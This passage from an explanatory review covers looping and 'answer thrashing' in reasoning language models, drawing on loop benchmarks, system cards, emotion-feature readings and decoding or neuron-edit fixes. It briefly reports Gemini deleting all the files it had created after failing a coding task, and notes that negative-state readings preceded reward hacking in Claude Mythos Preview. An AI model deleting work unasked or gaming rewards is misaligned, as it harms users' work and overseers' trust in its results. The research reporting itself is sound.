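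The same arithmetic suggests how a missing fact could start a loop. Suppose that in a model's training text, people who are asked when a bridge opened name the month 70% of the time and write "let me think" 30% of the time. If the model has no idea which month is right, it splits the 70% evenly, so each month gets about 5.8% and greedy decoding picks "let me think". This is an extrapolation from the artificial task, because there the map contains the answer and the model fails to use it, whereas here the model never learned the month.

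### Returning to the same mistake

In another loop, OpenThinker3-1.5B was trying to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It first worked out, correctly, that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in the even positions. It then set the last digit aside but still required the digits in the other three even positions to add up to 18. This would make the last digit zero, which is not one of the available digits. The model identified the contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times.

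The researchers reproduced this behaviour with a different version of the map. In the new training examples, the walk takes one of the five paths at random, returns to the start if it misses the goal, and tries again. A perfect learner would give each path a 20% probability. The trained model came close, but it gave some paths slightly higher probabilities, and these tended to be the same paths on every visit to the junction.

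Under greedy decoding, that small preference was enough to cause a loop. The model visited its most frequent path an average of almost 12 times per test and reached the goal in only 44% of tests. Its first choice at the junction stayed the same from one visit to the next in 80% of cases, and its second choice in 60%. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so having taken it before can't explain why the model kept ranking it second. The researchers conclude that the errors themselves persist over time.

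Changing the training examples prevented these loops. When the examples made each path the model had already tried 10 percentage points less likely, it never repeated a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

Wolf and colleagues describe mathematically what a model would have to do to learn from its failed attempts. In their idealised rule, each time the model identifies a step as wrong, the step's logit falls by a fixed amount η:

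ℓ = ℓ₀ − ηm

where ℓ₀ is the original logit and m is the number of times the model has rejected the step. With η = 1, three rejections reduce the step's weight relative to the alternatives to 5% of its original value. Under this rule, a model can solve some problems in a moderate number of attempts that would take an enormous number of independent ones.

The rule works only if the model can often identify the earliest wrong step. Wolf and colleagues prove that a model that identifies errors only in the second half of its solution may make 2^(n/2) attempts without becoming more likely to get the first step right, where n is the number of steps. For a 20-step solution, that is 1,024 attempts. The divisibility problem is a small example of late detection, since the model noticed the impossible last digit but did not correct the earlier requirement that had produced it.

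### Loops of numbers and loops of sentences

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. It includes long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of decimal places, and puzzles with many dependent steps. A model repeats a digit or group of digits in a numerical loop, and whole sentences in a statement loop.

Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, while statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced statement loops on 45% of the problems, compared with under 1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5% of the problems with their reasoning modes on, and almost all of these loops were numerical.

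Some numerical loops may be correct answers. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point. The researchers count any repeated digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop, so they would count this correct answer as a loop if the model wrote one digit per token.

They also report no clear relationship between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. In their own figures, size seems to help within some model families but not others. Total loop rates fell from 62% to 56% and 50% as the R1-Distill-Qwen models grew from 7 to 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the three Qwen3 models they tested all looped on about 30% of the problems.

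Duan and colleagues describe how a typical statement loop develops. The model gets stuck and writes something like "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try". It then starts more sentences with "But" or "Wait" and pays more attention to earlier words of this kind. Next, it begins to repeat the same reasoning in different words. The researchers sorted sentences into 200 groups by the model's internal representations of them, and found that the same groups recurred in a cycle before any sentence repeated word for word.

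Once exact repetition begins, the next token becomes almost certain. The researchers attribute this to a V-shaped attention pattern, in which the model attends mostly to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones, and very little to the long stretch between. When copies of one passage fill the recent text, the model attends mainly to those copies, which makes another copy more likely. The evidence is observational, since it shows attention and repetition rising together. It fits the self-reinforcing repetition described in the previous section.

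The map experiments in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* suggest that very little training data is enough to create such feedback. When one training example in 1,000 did nothing but alternate between the start and the junction, the model's probability of going back rose towards 100% as a loop continued. Without those examples, that probability stayed roughly constant.

### What a higher temperature repairs

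All nine models in the AIME tests looped less as the temperature rose, and most of the loops eventually disappeared. The student models still wrote longer replies than their teacher, which suggests that randomness helped them leave loops but didn't make them better at finding the next step.

In one version of the artificial task, the training examples sometimes explored a wrong path. At a temperature of 1, the trained model needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal within the limit in 72% of tests. When the model had to choose among five equally likely paths, its errors were small, and raising the temperature increased its success rate from 44% to about 99%. Its walks were then about as short as a perfect learner's.

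Duan and colleagues compared three decoding settings, with temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 1. The settings also allowed different numbers of candidate tokens, so temperature may not account for the whole difference between them. Each cell lists the share of LoopBench problems that produced a loop at each temperature, from lowest to highest.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
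| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31% → 17% → 15% | 61% → 45% → 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% → 19% → 9% | 10% → 10% → 2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20% → 28% → 39% | 33% → 13% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51% → 19% → 15% | 1% → 1% → 3% |

The reasoning models had far fewer statement loops at the highest temperature. Numerical loops were more persistent, and in Phi-4-reasoning they almost doubled. This may be because a sentence after "Wait" can continue in many reasonable ways, while the next digit of a calculation has only one correct value.

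### Warning signs before a loop

Since a statement loop usually begins before the wording repeats exactly, Duan and colleagues tried to predict it. They trained a probe to distinguish looping text from normal text. For each new sentence i, it produces a score xᵢ, which is higher when the sentence resembles looping text. A running total then accumulates the excess over a normal value r:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

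The total returns to zero if the scores are low enough, so a single odd sentence has little effect. The method raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the method requires three sentences in a row above it. If every sentence's score exceeds the normal value by 0.5, the total passes 4 at the ninth sentence and the method raises the alarm at the eleventh.

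Across eight models, the method detected 64% to 76% of loops before exact repetition began. The average warning came 37 to 51 sentences early, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal replies. This rate would be a serious problem in practice, where normal replies outnumber looping ones, though the researchers, who tested on equal numbers of each, call it low.

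Ordinary questions cause far fewer loops. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced statement loops on 6% of a sample of graduate-level questions. At that rate, 1,000 replies would contain about 60 loops. A detector that catches 74% of loops and falsely flags 24% of other replies would catch about 44 of them and interrupt about 226 normal replies, so only about one alarm in six would be correct.

The false-alarm rate is also surprisingly high given how the researchers set the threshold. They took the highest total in 50 normal replies and raised it by at least 20%. If the test replies had resembled those 50, about 2% or fewer should have exceeded the threshold. The threshold evidently did not work as well on new replies.

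### How a reply runs to the limit

A model can get stuck in a loop that it could have escaped at first. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model may stop after each attempt at a problem. In one case, the chance of stopping is always 30%. In the other, it starts at 30% and halves each time, to 15%, 7.5% and so on, as it might if each failed attempt made another one more likely.

| Attempts completed | Still running, constant chance | Still running, halving chance |
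|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 60% |
| 4 | 24% | 53% |
| 8 | 6% | 51% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 51% |

If the chance of stopping halves after each attempt, about half of the replies never end, even though the model could stop after any attempt. Every reply would eventually end if the chance stayed constant. In the halving case, nearly all the replies that end do so in the first few attempts, so a higher output limit would hardly increase the number that finish.

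*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nonsensical prompts, which contain no real problem to solve, lead to extremely long replies. Its method, RARETRAP, estimates the chance that a prompt from a fixed distribution leads to a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. For the open models, it also estimates the chance that almost the whole reply is repetition. The prompt distribution was the same for all the models in the table.

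| Model | At least 20,000 tokens | Almost entirely repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 1.3% | Not measured |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 0.6% |
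| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.1% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.03% | Not measured |

The researchers name Qwen3-14B as the lowest of the open models, but their estimate for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning is lower. The two columns support the distinction between repetition and non-termination. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning wrote highly repetitive replies to about 6% of the prompts, and nearly all of those replies must have ended before 20,000 tokens.

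Eshra and colleagues stress that these are not estimates of how often the models fail in ordinary use. Even switching to a different set of nonsensical prompts raised the rate for GPT-OSS-20B from 1.8% to 31%. The figure for Claude also needs qualifying because its provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts. If none of the blocked prompts counted as a long reply, the rate among the prompts Claude answered would be about 0.12%. Nearly all the GPT-5.4 replies that reached the limit consisted entirely of hidden reasoning, so the user would have received no text.

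The estimates are also rough. Nemotron-Nano-9B has an estimated 0.9% chance of reaching 20,000 tokens but a 1.5% chance of reaching 100,000, which is impossible because every reply that reaches 100,000 tokens also reaches 20,000.

The results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B are a more plausible guide to what happens after 20,000 tokens. The model passed that point on 16% of the prompts and reached 100,000 tokens on 11.5%. If the chance of stopping had been constant, only about 0.01% of replies would have reached 100,000. This looks like the falling chance of stopping in the illustration, but differences between prompts could produce the same pattern. Some prompts may lead to a short reply and others to an endless one, especially under greedy decoding, which the researchers used for the open models.

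### Missing premises and impossible puzzles

A problem with a missing premise is somewhat like a question about a fact the model never learned, because reasoning can't supply the missing information. Contest problems and nonsensical prompts are less similar, because a model could work out the answer to a contest problem, and a nonsensical prompt doesn't ask for one. *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan et al., 2025) claims in its title that models overthink more when a question lacks information they need.

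LoopBench contains similar cases, perhaps by accident. One of its sample puzzles asks for the shortest path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and every point between the start and the goal whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 is blocked. No path exists, because the sum has to rise from 0 to 36 in steps of 1 and every point where it equals 3 is blocked.

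Another sample puzzle has a false premise. Sixteen perfectly rational logicians stand in a four-by-four grid, each with a number they cannot see. They can see the other numbers in their row, and they know that every row adds up to 50. Each of them could find their own number at once by subtraction, yet in the puzzle none of them knows it for 35 rounds.

In a looping reply to a puzzle, quoted by Duan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B wrote, "This suggests that there is no solution, but the problem says there is one." It then attributed the contradiction to its own assumptions and continued. It is unclear whether that puzzle was impossible too, but the sentence shows how a question's wording can keep a model searching. Similarly, in the seahorse loops, the opening "Yes" commits the model to producing an emoji that it can't find.

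The theory by Wolf and colleagues helps explain why such questions are difficult. Its guarantee assumes that the model can reach a correct solution. If none exists, rejecting wrong attempts only leads to more wrong attempts, and the search can end properly only if the model accepts "there is no solution" as an answer. Training that rewards only solutions does little to teach the model to accept that answer.

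A model may recognise the problem and still not stop. In the longest replies to nonsensical prompts, Eshra and colleagues found that some models wrote that they were confused, were repeating themselves or should ask for clarification, and then carried on. The Phi-4 models in the AIME tests did much the same after announcing an answer. Writing "I should ask" does not end a reply unless the end-of-sequence token also becomes probable.

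There is much less evidence about facts. Some MiniMax models used up their output budget on reasoning, and some hallucinated answers kept repeating a false statement, but neither finding shows that missing knowledge caused the loop. A model can also lack information it needs and still stop, as the reasoning models in AbstentionBench often did.

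## Writing one answer after reasoning to another

A model can also loop over a problem it has already solved. Its reasoning reaches one answer, but it writes another, points out the mistake and then repeats it. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and has reported it in training transcripts of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In the clearest case, the model has all the facts it needs, so "I don't know" would be the wrong reply.

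### A triangle with two areas

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes excerpts from a transcript in which the model had to find the area S of a triangle. The model reduced the problem to −½S = −12. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model first wrote 48, then redid the multiplication and got 24, but still gave 48 as its final answer.

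The model then writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident." After several more attempts, it blames a demon, accepts 48, changes to 24 and returns to 48. It adds, in capitals, that its fingers are possessed. The last lines repeat the correct calculation, S = 24, and then give the area as 48 cm². Someone who read only the final line would get a wrong answer with no sign of a conflict.

Unlike many of the models in Tsui's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 detected its own mistake without an added "Wait". It did so repeatedly and identified the correct number, but kept writing the wrong one.

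### A wrong answer key

Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. For the triangle problem, training had rewarded the model more for answering 48 than for answering 24. The company concludes that the model memorised 48 and that this memory conflicts with its correct working.

Reinforcement learning could produce such a conflict. Suppose the model attempts the triangle problem 100 times, and 96 attempts end in 24 and four in 48. If the answer key wrongly lists 48, only those four get a reward, and training makes everything in them more likely, including any working that pointed to 24. Training on thousands of correctly marked problems also rewards sound algebra. The model therefore learns both to calculate properly and to write 48 as the answer to this problem.

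Two pieces of evidence from inside the model support the explanation. Anthropic used an attribution graph, the kind of feature map that Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude 3.5 Haiku, to trace the answer "48" back to a "say 48" feature. This feature was already active while the model processed the problem statement, before it had written any working. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activations in words. For one token of the problem statement, the oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

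This is good evidence of memorisation, but it comes from a single transcript. A stronger test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and check whether the model then settles on 24.

A toy calculation shows how the same model can write both numbers. Suppose only "24" and "48" can come next, and the memorised answer always gives "48" a logit of 3. The working gives "24" a logit that depends on the preceding words.

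| Text so far | Logit of "24" | Logit of "48" | Probability of "48" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(−12)(−2) =" | 6 | 3 | 4.7% |
| "The area of triangle XYZ is" | 2 | 3 | 73.1% |

The model would then get the multiplication right and the conclusion wrong, as it does in the last lines of the transcript. The transcript doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because the first 48 came straight after the equation. Each new 48 may also make the next one more likely, through the self-reinforcing repetition that Xu and colleagues measured.

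### How this differs from the seahorse loop

Answer thrashing resembles the seahorse loop on the page, since both consist of wrong attempts and exasperated corrections. The steps behind them are different.

| Step | Triangle | Seahorse emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a right answer to write? | Yes, 24 | No such emoji exists |
| What has the model worked out or learned? | The right answer | The false claim that the emoji exists |
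| Why does it write something else? | A memorised answer competes with the working | The output step has to pick some other symbol |
| What does it write next time? | Usually the same wrong number | Often a different animal |
| What would end the loop properly? | Writing 24 and stopping | Saying that there is no seahorse emoji |

Claude writes "24" several times in the transcript, so its failure also differs from that of MiniMax's model, which had lost the ability to write a singer's name. More factual knowledge would help with the emoji but not with the triangle.

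### From answers to memorised sequences

Wrong answer keys explain only some cases of answer thrashing. In its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports the behaviour in more varied situations, including with variable names in code. Anthropic now suspects that memorised sequences in general can cause it.

*Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of the card, describes two examples. In one, the model repeatedly writes "81.0 mW" although its reasoning points to 405 or 810 mW, and it also writes, "I keep writing the wrong number!" In the other, it tries to write the variable name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but produces "UseFieldNameByDefault".

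The variable name is better evidence for the wider explanation than the milliwatt example. A variable name is not the answer to a problem, so a wrong answer key is an unlikely cause, and the model could easily have written a familiar sequence that begins with the same word instead. In the milliwatt example, if the reasoning still allowed both 405 and 810, the model was partly undecided as well as unable to write what it had worked out.

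Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of transcripts and that it was about 70% less common in Mythos Preview's training than in Opus 4.6's. If the 0.01% figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. The model usually recovers and gives the user the right response, but occasionally it gives up and returns an empty result, such as a list with no items.

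These rates are from training. Anthropic saw no distressed thrashing in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and does not expect an appreciable amount in real use of either model. That is plausible if the cause is memorisation, because a user's question would then have to closely match a training problem whose answer the model had memorised to trigger thrashing.

### Thirty changes of mind

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, tracks "sustained uncertainty", in which the model commits to an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times. This behaviour is broader than answer thrashing, which has no separate section. The rate never rose above 4% of the transcripts sampled during Opus 5's later training, while for Claude Opus 4.8 it passed 10% early on.

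In the printed example, the model works on a probability problem with two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. It finds an argument for each, gives 1/3 as its final answer, then starts over and rates the two as about equally likely to be right. It changes its answer 30 times before settling on one.

This is a self-correction loop, but it isn't answer thrashing as the earlier cards describe it, because the model writes the answer it currently favours and then changes its preference repeatedly. A useful reply would state both readings of the question and the answer to each. The two behaviours need different remedies. The 4% and the 0.01% measure different behaviours, so the difference between them isn't evidence that thrashing has become 400 times as common.

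### Emotion features during thrashing

The language of these transcripts led Anthropic to look for matching activity inside the models. The researchers used sparse autoencoders on Opus 4.6 and interpreted each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

A feature that the card describes as representing panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing. A feature for self-deprecating admissions of error, mostly about misspeaking or mistyping, was also active. A frustration feature was active in some episodes.

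None of these features is specific to thrashing. The panic feature was also active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress, and Anthropic estimates that it was genuinely active in about 0.5% of training episodes. At a thrashing rate of 0.03%, at most about one in 15 of those episodes could have involved thrashing.

The frustration feature was also active while the model was stuck on an integral, I. The model kept rearranging the equation until it arrived at I = I, which is true but useless. It wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and then called the integral's symmetry amazing. The feature might reflect a state that the cheerful remark conceals, or it might equally respond to failed attempts regardless of the text's tone.

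For Mythos Preview, the researchers measured directions associated with emotion words and averaged the readings over 40 examples of thrashing. The readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high through the loop, and returned to normal when the model recovered. Those for "safe", "content" and "calm" fell and returned to normal at the same points.

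The same card describes a task in which a model failed for a different reason. The model needed a tool for running commands, but the tool returned no output. It tried 847 times, with increasingly unusual workarounds. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, "desperate" rose gradually, and "sorry" rose at the end as the model repeatedly drafted an apology. This case is more like a question about a missing fact than the triangle case is, because the model could not get the information it needed and kept trying.

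### What such a reading measures

A reading of this kind is a dot product, like a logit. It measures how far the vector at one token points in a chosen direction, such as the one labelled "desperate". Anthropic's charts of the failed tasks convert the readings to a common scale:

z = (x − average) / standard deviation

If the average is 2, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the current reading is 3.5, then z is 3, which means the reading is three standard deviations above average. A z of 3 does not mean that the model is three times as desperate as usual, or desperate at all.

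A model needs some representation of despair to continue a novel about a desperate character, and that representation would be active while it wrote the character's lines. A high reading therefore shows that the concept is active. The timing provides some further evidence, because the readings change when the conflict begins and ends. But the wording changes at about the same points, so the readings may partly track the angry text.

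Researchers could test whether the representation affects the model's behaviour by suppressing it and checking whether the loop becomes shorter. Even a clear result would not show whether the model feels anything when the representation is active, and there is no agreed way to determine that from a vector.

### The welfare reading and the functional one

Anthropic discusses thrashing in the model welfare sections of its system cards, which consider whether a model's own interests could matter morally. It says it is uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies to Claude. In interviews before the release of Opus 4.6, the model called thrashing a plausible candidate for bad experience. One instance described it as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". It argued that if a system of its kind can suffer at all, one would expect it to suffer when what it computes conflicts with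 what it is compelled to do.

The argument is rightly conditional. It identifies a kind of conflict that often accompanies distress in people, and the transcripts do contain such a conflict. But the compulsion comes from within the model. Training produced both the "say 48" feature and the ability to solve −½S = −12 in the same network, and neither obviously represents the model's "real" preference about what to write.

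A functional account can explain this behaviour without feelings. A memorised sequence competes with a calculation, and the model writes the wrong number. It is then likely to complain, because people complain when they keep making the same mistake. The remark about possessed fingers fits this account well, since the model has no fingers and must have learned the phrase from human writing. But using a learned phrase doesn't prove that the model feels nothing, because people also describe their feelings in phrases they have learned.

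The model's reports about itself cannot decide between the two. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that what models say about their welfare depends heavily on the circumstances of the conversation. Claude Opus 5 said in 97% of its interview responses that its reports about itself were unreliable. It also put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41% on average, compared with 24% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to Opus 5's greater willingness to accept the philosophical view that interests can matter morally without conscious experience.

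The functional account also gives a practical reason to pay attention to the readings. In some cases, readings for negative states rose before Mythos Preview engaged in reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly). Anthropic reports similar observations for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the link is causal, reducing these states could improve behaviour whether or not the model suffers.

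### Gemini's self-condemning loops

Google's Gemini produced even harsher language, but for a different reason. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the reports to between June and early August 2025. *Self-loathing AI* (Cook, 2025) reproduces a screenshot in which Gemini, having failed to solve a programming problem, wrote, "The code is cursed, the test is cursed, and I am a fool." It then said it would delete all the files it had created, and Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* says that it did.

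Another user had asked Gemini to fix a bug. PC Gamer reports that after repeated failures, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and the planet. It extended the list to all possible and impossible universes, then to everything and nothing, and then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Like other degenerate text, the reply moves from variations on a sentence to exact repetition. Perhaps the exact repetition began once Gemini had nothing larger left to name.

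Gemini had failed at a task and kept commenting on the failure. This is more like Claude's 847 attempts with the broken tool than like the triangle case, because nothing in these excerpts suggests that Gemini had worked out a right answer and then written a wrong one.

Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product work on Google's AI Studio, called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug" on 7 August and said the company was working on a fix. According to Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson later said the company had since made updates and was still working on a permanent solution. The term "looping bug" fairly describes the 86 repetitions but doesn't explain why the model began to condemn itself.

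Failed tasks seem to bring out milder versions of this language in other models too. In a sample of Claude Opus 5's conversations on Anthropic's chat service, the company's automated graders found negative emotion in 3.8%, and 94% of those involved a failed task. In 35% of the negative conversations, or about 1.3% of the sample, the failure was inaccurate or invented information from Claude.

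## Changes to generation that break loops

Decoding software can stop repetition like Gemini's 86 repeats of "I am a disgrace" by lowering the scores of words the model has already used. This doesn't give the model new information, so a loop over an uncertain fact may continue in different words. Developers can also edit the model's weights or train it further, with mixed results.

### Penalising words that have already appeared

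Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced the repetition penalty to stop greedy decoding from repeating itself. It lowers the score of every token the model has already written. In the form that is now standard, the new logit z′ of such a token is

z′ = z/θ if z is positive, and z′ = θz if z is negative

where z is the original logit and θ is the strength of the penalty. A θ of 1 has no effect, and Keskar and colleagues recommended about 1.2. (Their printed formula also divides negative logits, which would make those tokens more likely.)

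Suppose a reply has mentioned the Harrowmere Bridge and its next sentence begins "The Harrowmere". For simplicity, only three tokens can follow. The table gives their logits, with probabilities in brackets.

| Next token | Already used? | No penalty | θ = 1.15 | θ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bridge" | Yes | 6.00 (73.1%) | 5.22 (55.4%) | 4.62 (40.5%) |
| "Viaduct" | No | 5.00 (26.9%) | 5.00 (44.5%) | 5.00 (59.4%) |
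| "opened" | Yes | −1.00 (0.1%) | −1.15 (0.1%) | −1.30 (0.1%) |

At a repetition penalty of 1.3, greedy decoding writes "The Harrowmere Viaduct", which is wrong. The penalty depends only on whether a word has already appeared, so it lowers the scores of both words repeated in a loop and names that need to recur.

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, found a similar effect in program code. They asked Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, for a long Rust program 30 times at each of three penalty settings. With no penalty or a penalty of 1.15, they found no corrupted code. At 1.3, 22 of the 30 replies ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, and at least 20 of those contained invalid code. For example, the model replaced the command "writeln!" with "writable!", which doesn't exist. The larger Gemma 4 31B wrote clean code at all three settings,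 so a safe value for one model may be too high for another.

The penalty is also poorly suited to a self-correction loop that alternates between two answers. If a reply has already tried both "March" and "June", the formula divides both logits by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. With a penalty of 1.3, logits of 6 and 5 become 4.62 and 3.85. An untried "October" with a logit of 4.7 would then come first, so the penalty would add another wrong month to the loop.

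A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a token's logit for each time the token has appeared. At 0.3 per appearance, a full stop that has appeared 50 times has its logit lowered by 15. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) found in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that a frequency penalty fails badly in long chains of thought, because it eventually suppresses common tokens that the model needs. The model may then repeat one token until its penalty is too high, move on to another, and repeat that.

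Their alternative depends on repeated sequences and on how recently a token appeared. It finds repeated passages the way file compression does, but searches only the last few hundred tokens. A token that continues a recent repetition adds little to the compressed size, so it gets a lower score than a token that is new to the text. With their settings, the difference can reach about 2.7 logits, which multiplies the odds in favour of the new token by about 15.

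Ginart and colleagues tested the new penalty on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, using science questions and competition mathematics. It almost eliminated degenerate repetition, even under greedy decoding. With the ordinary repetition penalty, up to about 4% of replies still degenerated at low temperatures. The new penalty changes a loop's wording but left accuracy essentially unchanged. It may also interfere with requests for repetition, such as writing the letter "a" 100 times.

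### Token limits and loop detectors

A token limit caps the cost of a loop. If a normal reply takes 500 tokens, a looping reply that runs to a limit of 8,000 costs as much as 16 normal ones. Lowering the limit saves money but also cuts off long replies that would have ended properly.

Software can stop a loop sooner if it detects the repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues wrote a detector that flags a reply if it ends with at least three exact copies of a passage of 5 to 40 tokens. It also flags four consecutive lines with the same content, ignoring differences in list numbers, capitalisation and spacing.

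People judged 44 of 81 replies to be repetitive. The detector found 36 of these and wrongly flagged five of the others. The loops it missed repeated longer blocks or varied their wording. Some false alarms came from useful checks. Before listing the constellations, for example, Gemma 4 31B sometimes went through the last letters of the alphabet and wrote "(none)" after each. The detector counted this as a loop, although the model went on to give a complete list. If the detector had been used to stop replies as they were written, it would have cut those answers off.

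Once a detector has stopped a reply, the software can return an error or try again. Gemma 4 31B looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of the television series *The Wire*. If attempts are independent, three in a row would all loop about 24% of the time, so trying again would often produce a reply that ends. But the titles could still be wrong. Limits and detectors change only the length of a reply, as do the early warnings from hidden states described above if software uses them only to stop generation.

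### Editing neurons in Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI tried to remove loops by changing a small part of the model. They asked four Gemma 4 models for eight factual lists, including the episodes of *The Wire* and *Firefly*, the 151 original Pokémon and the 88 official constellations. Each model answered every prompt eight times with its reasoning mode on and eight times with it off, for 128 replies per model. They limited replies to 1,536 tokens and used a temperature of 0.7 with no repetition penalty.

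Some replies repeated a short phrase until the limit. Others kept numbering a list but gave the same answer on every line. In one case, the smallest model, E2B, named mostly correct constellations in the first 47 entries and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41.

To find the components involved, the researchers recorded a looping reply and switched off the attention or feed-forward part of each layer in turn. They measured how much this changed the probability of the next token in the loop. In the layers that looked promising, they scored each feed-forward neuron n with

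Δₙ = −Σ aₙ · ∂(log p)/∂aₙ

where aₙ is the neuron's activation, p is the probability of the loop's token, and the sum covers positions in the text. The score estimates how much log p would change if the neuron wrote nothing to the residual stream. A score of −0.1, for instance, means that silencing the neuron should lower p by about 10%. The researchers then edited the highest-ranked candidates and generated full replies to see which edits reduced looping.

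The full replies were necessary because the component that produces a repeated word may be a poor place to prevent it. In one E2B loop, "Scor" (the start of "Scorpius") had a probability of 99.997%, and switching off one part of layer 13 lowered it to 1.7%. But removing neurons from a nearby layer only made the model repeat a different constellation. The researchers eventually chose a neuron in layer 10. Silencing it changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.01 percentage points at any one position, so they think its influence builds up over hundreds of tokens.

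They reversed the sign of that neuron's output, so that it pushed away from the loop instead of towards it. This change eliminated all 13 loops in E2B's 128 replies. Their preferred version, which did less harm to other tasks, reversed the output slightly less strongly and amplified a second neuron. In E4B and 31B, they silenced neurons. In the 26B model, they switched off three of the 3,840 experts, which are small feed-forward networks. Each layer has many experts and sends each token through a few of them.

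They then froze the edits and tested them with new random seeds on six new prompts, four of which were rewordings of the originals.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 original replies | Loops in 96 new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

The one-neuron edit in the title did much worse on the new prompts than on the original ones. It fixed five of E2B's six loops but caused three new ones, leaving four. The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the chosen edit beat all five random edits of the same size, with reasoning on and off. For 26B, some random edits worked as well as the chosen one. All the loops in the new test came from the four reworded prompts, so the results provide little evidence about other tasks.

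The ranking of neurons also varied widely when the researchers repeated the analysis on six looping replies from E4B and six from 31B. The method can help find edits worth trying, but it hasn't identified a fixed set of neurons that causes loops.

The edits did little harm on ordinary tasks. Across five tests of mathematics, science questions, truthfulness and following instructions, the preferred edits changed scores by between −0.9 and +2.0 percentage points. On three further tests the changes ranged from −3.4 to +4.0 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The clearest damage was to long lists. On the new prompts, E2B gave about 70% of the required items, down from about 80%, and 81 of its 96 replies ended by themselves, down from 90. The other three models' lists were about as complete as before, so the edit removed repetition without adding correct items.

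### When the loop continues in new words

The two larger models had a different problem in longer replies. Lazaridis and colleagues raised the limit to about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and used the three hardest prompts, on *The Wire*, *Firefly* and the constellations. The models often went into doom loops, where they kept correcting themselves until they either started repeating word for word or reached the limit. In one reply, 31B used thousands of tokens on a single episode title and wrote "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly".

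Each row of the table covers 48 replies with reasoning on.

| Model | Repetition penalty | Repeating at the limit | Still correcting at the limit | Ended by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | None | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | None | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B, original | 1.15 | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited | 1.15 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B, original | None | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | None | 12 | 26 | 10 |
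| 31B, original | 1.15 | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited | 1.15 | 7 | 19 | 22 |

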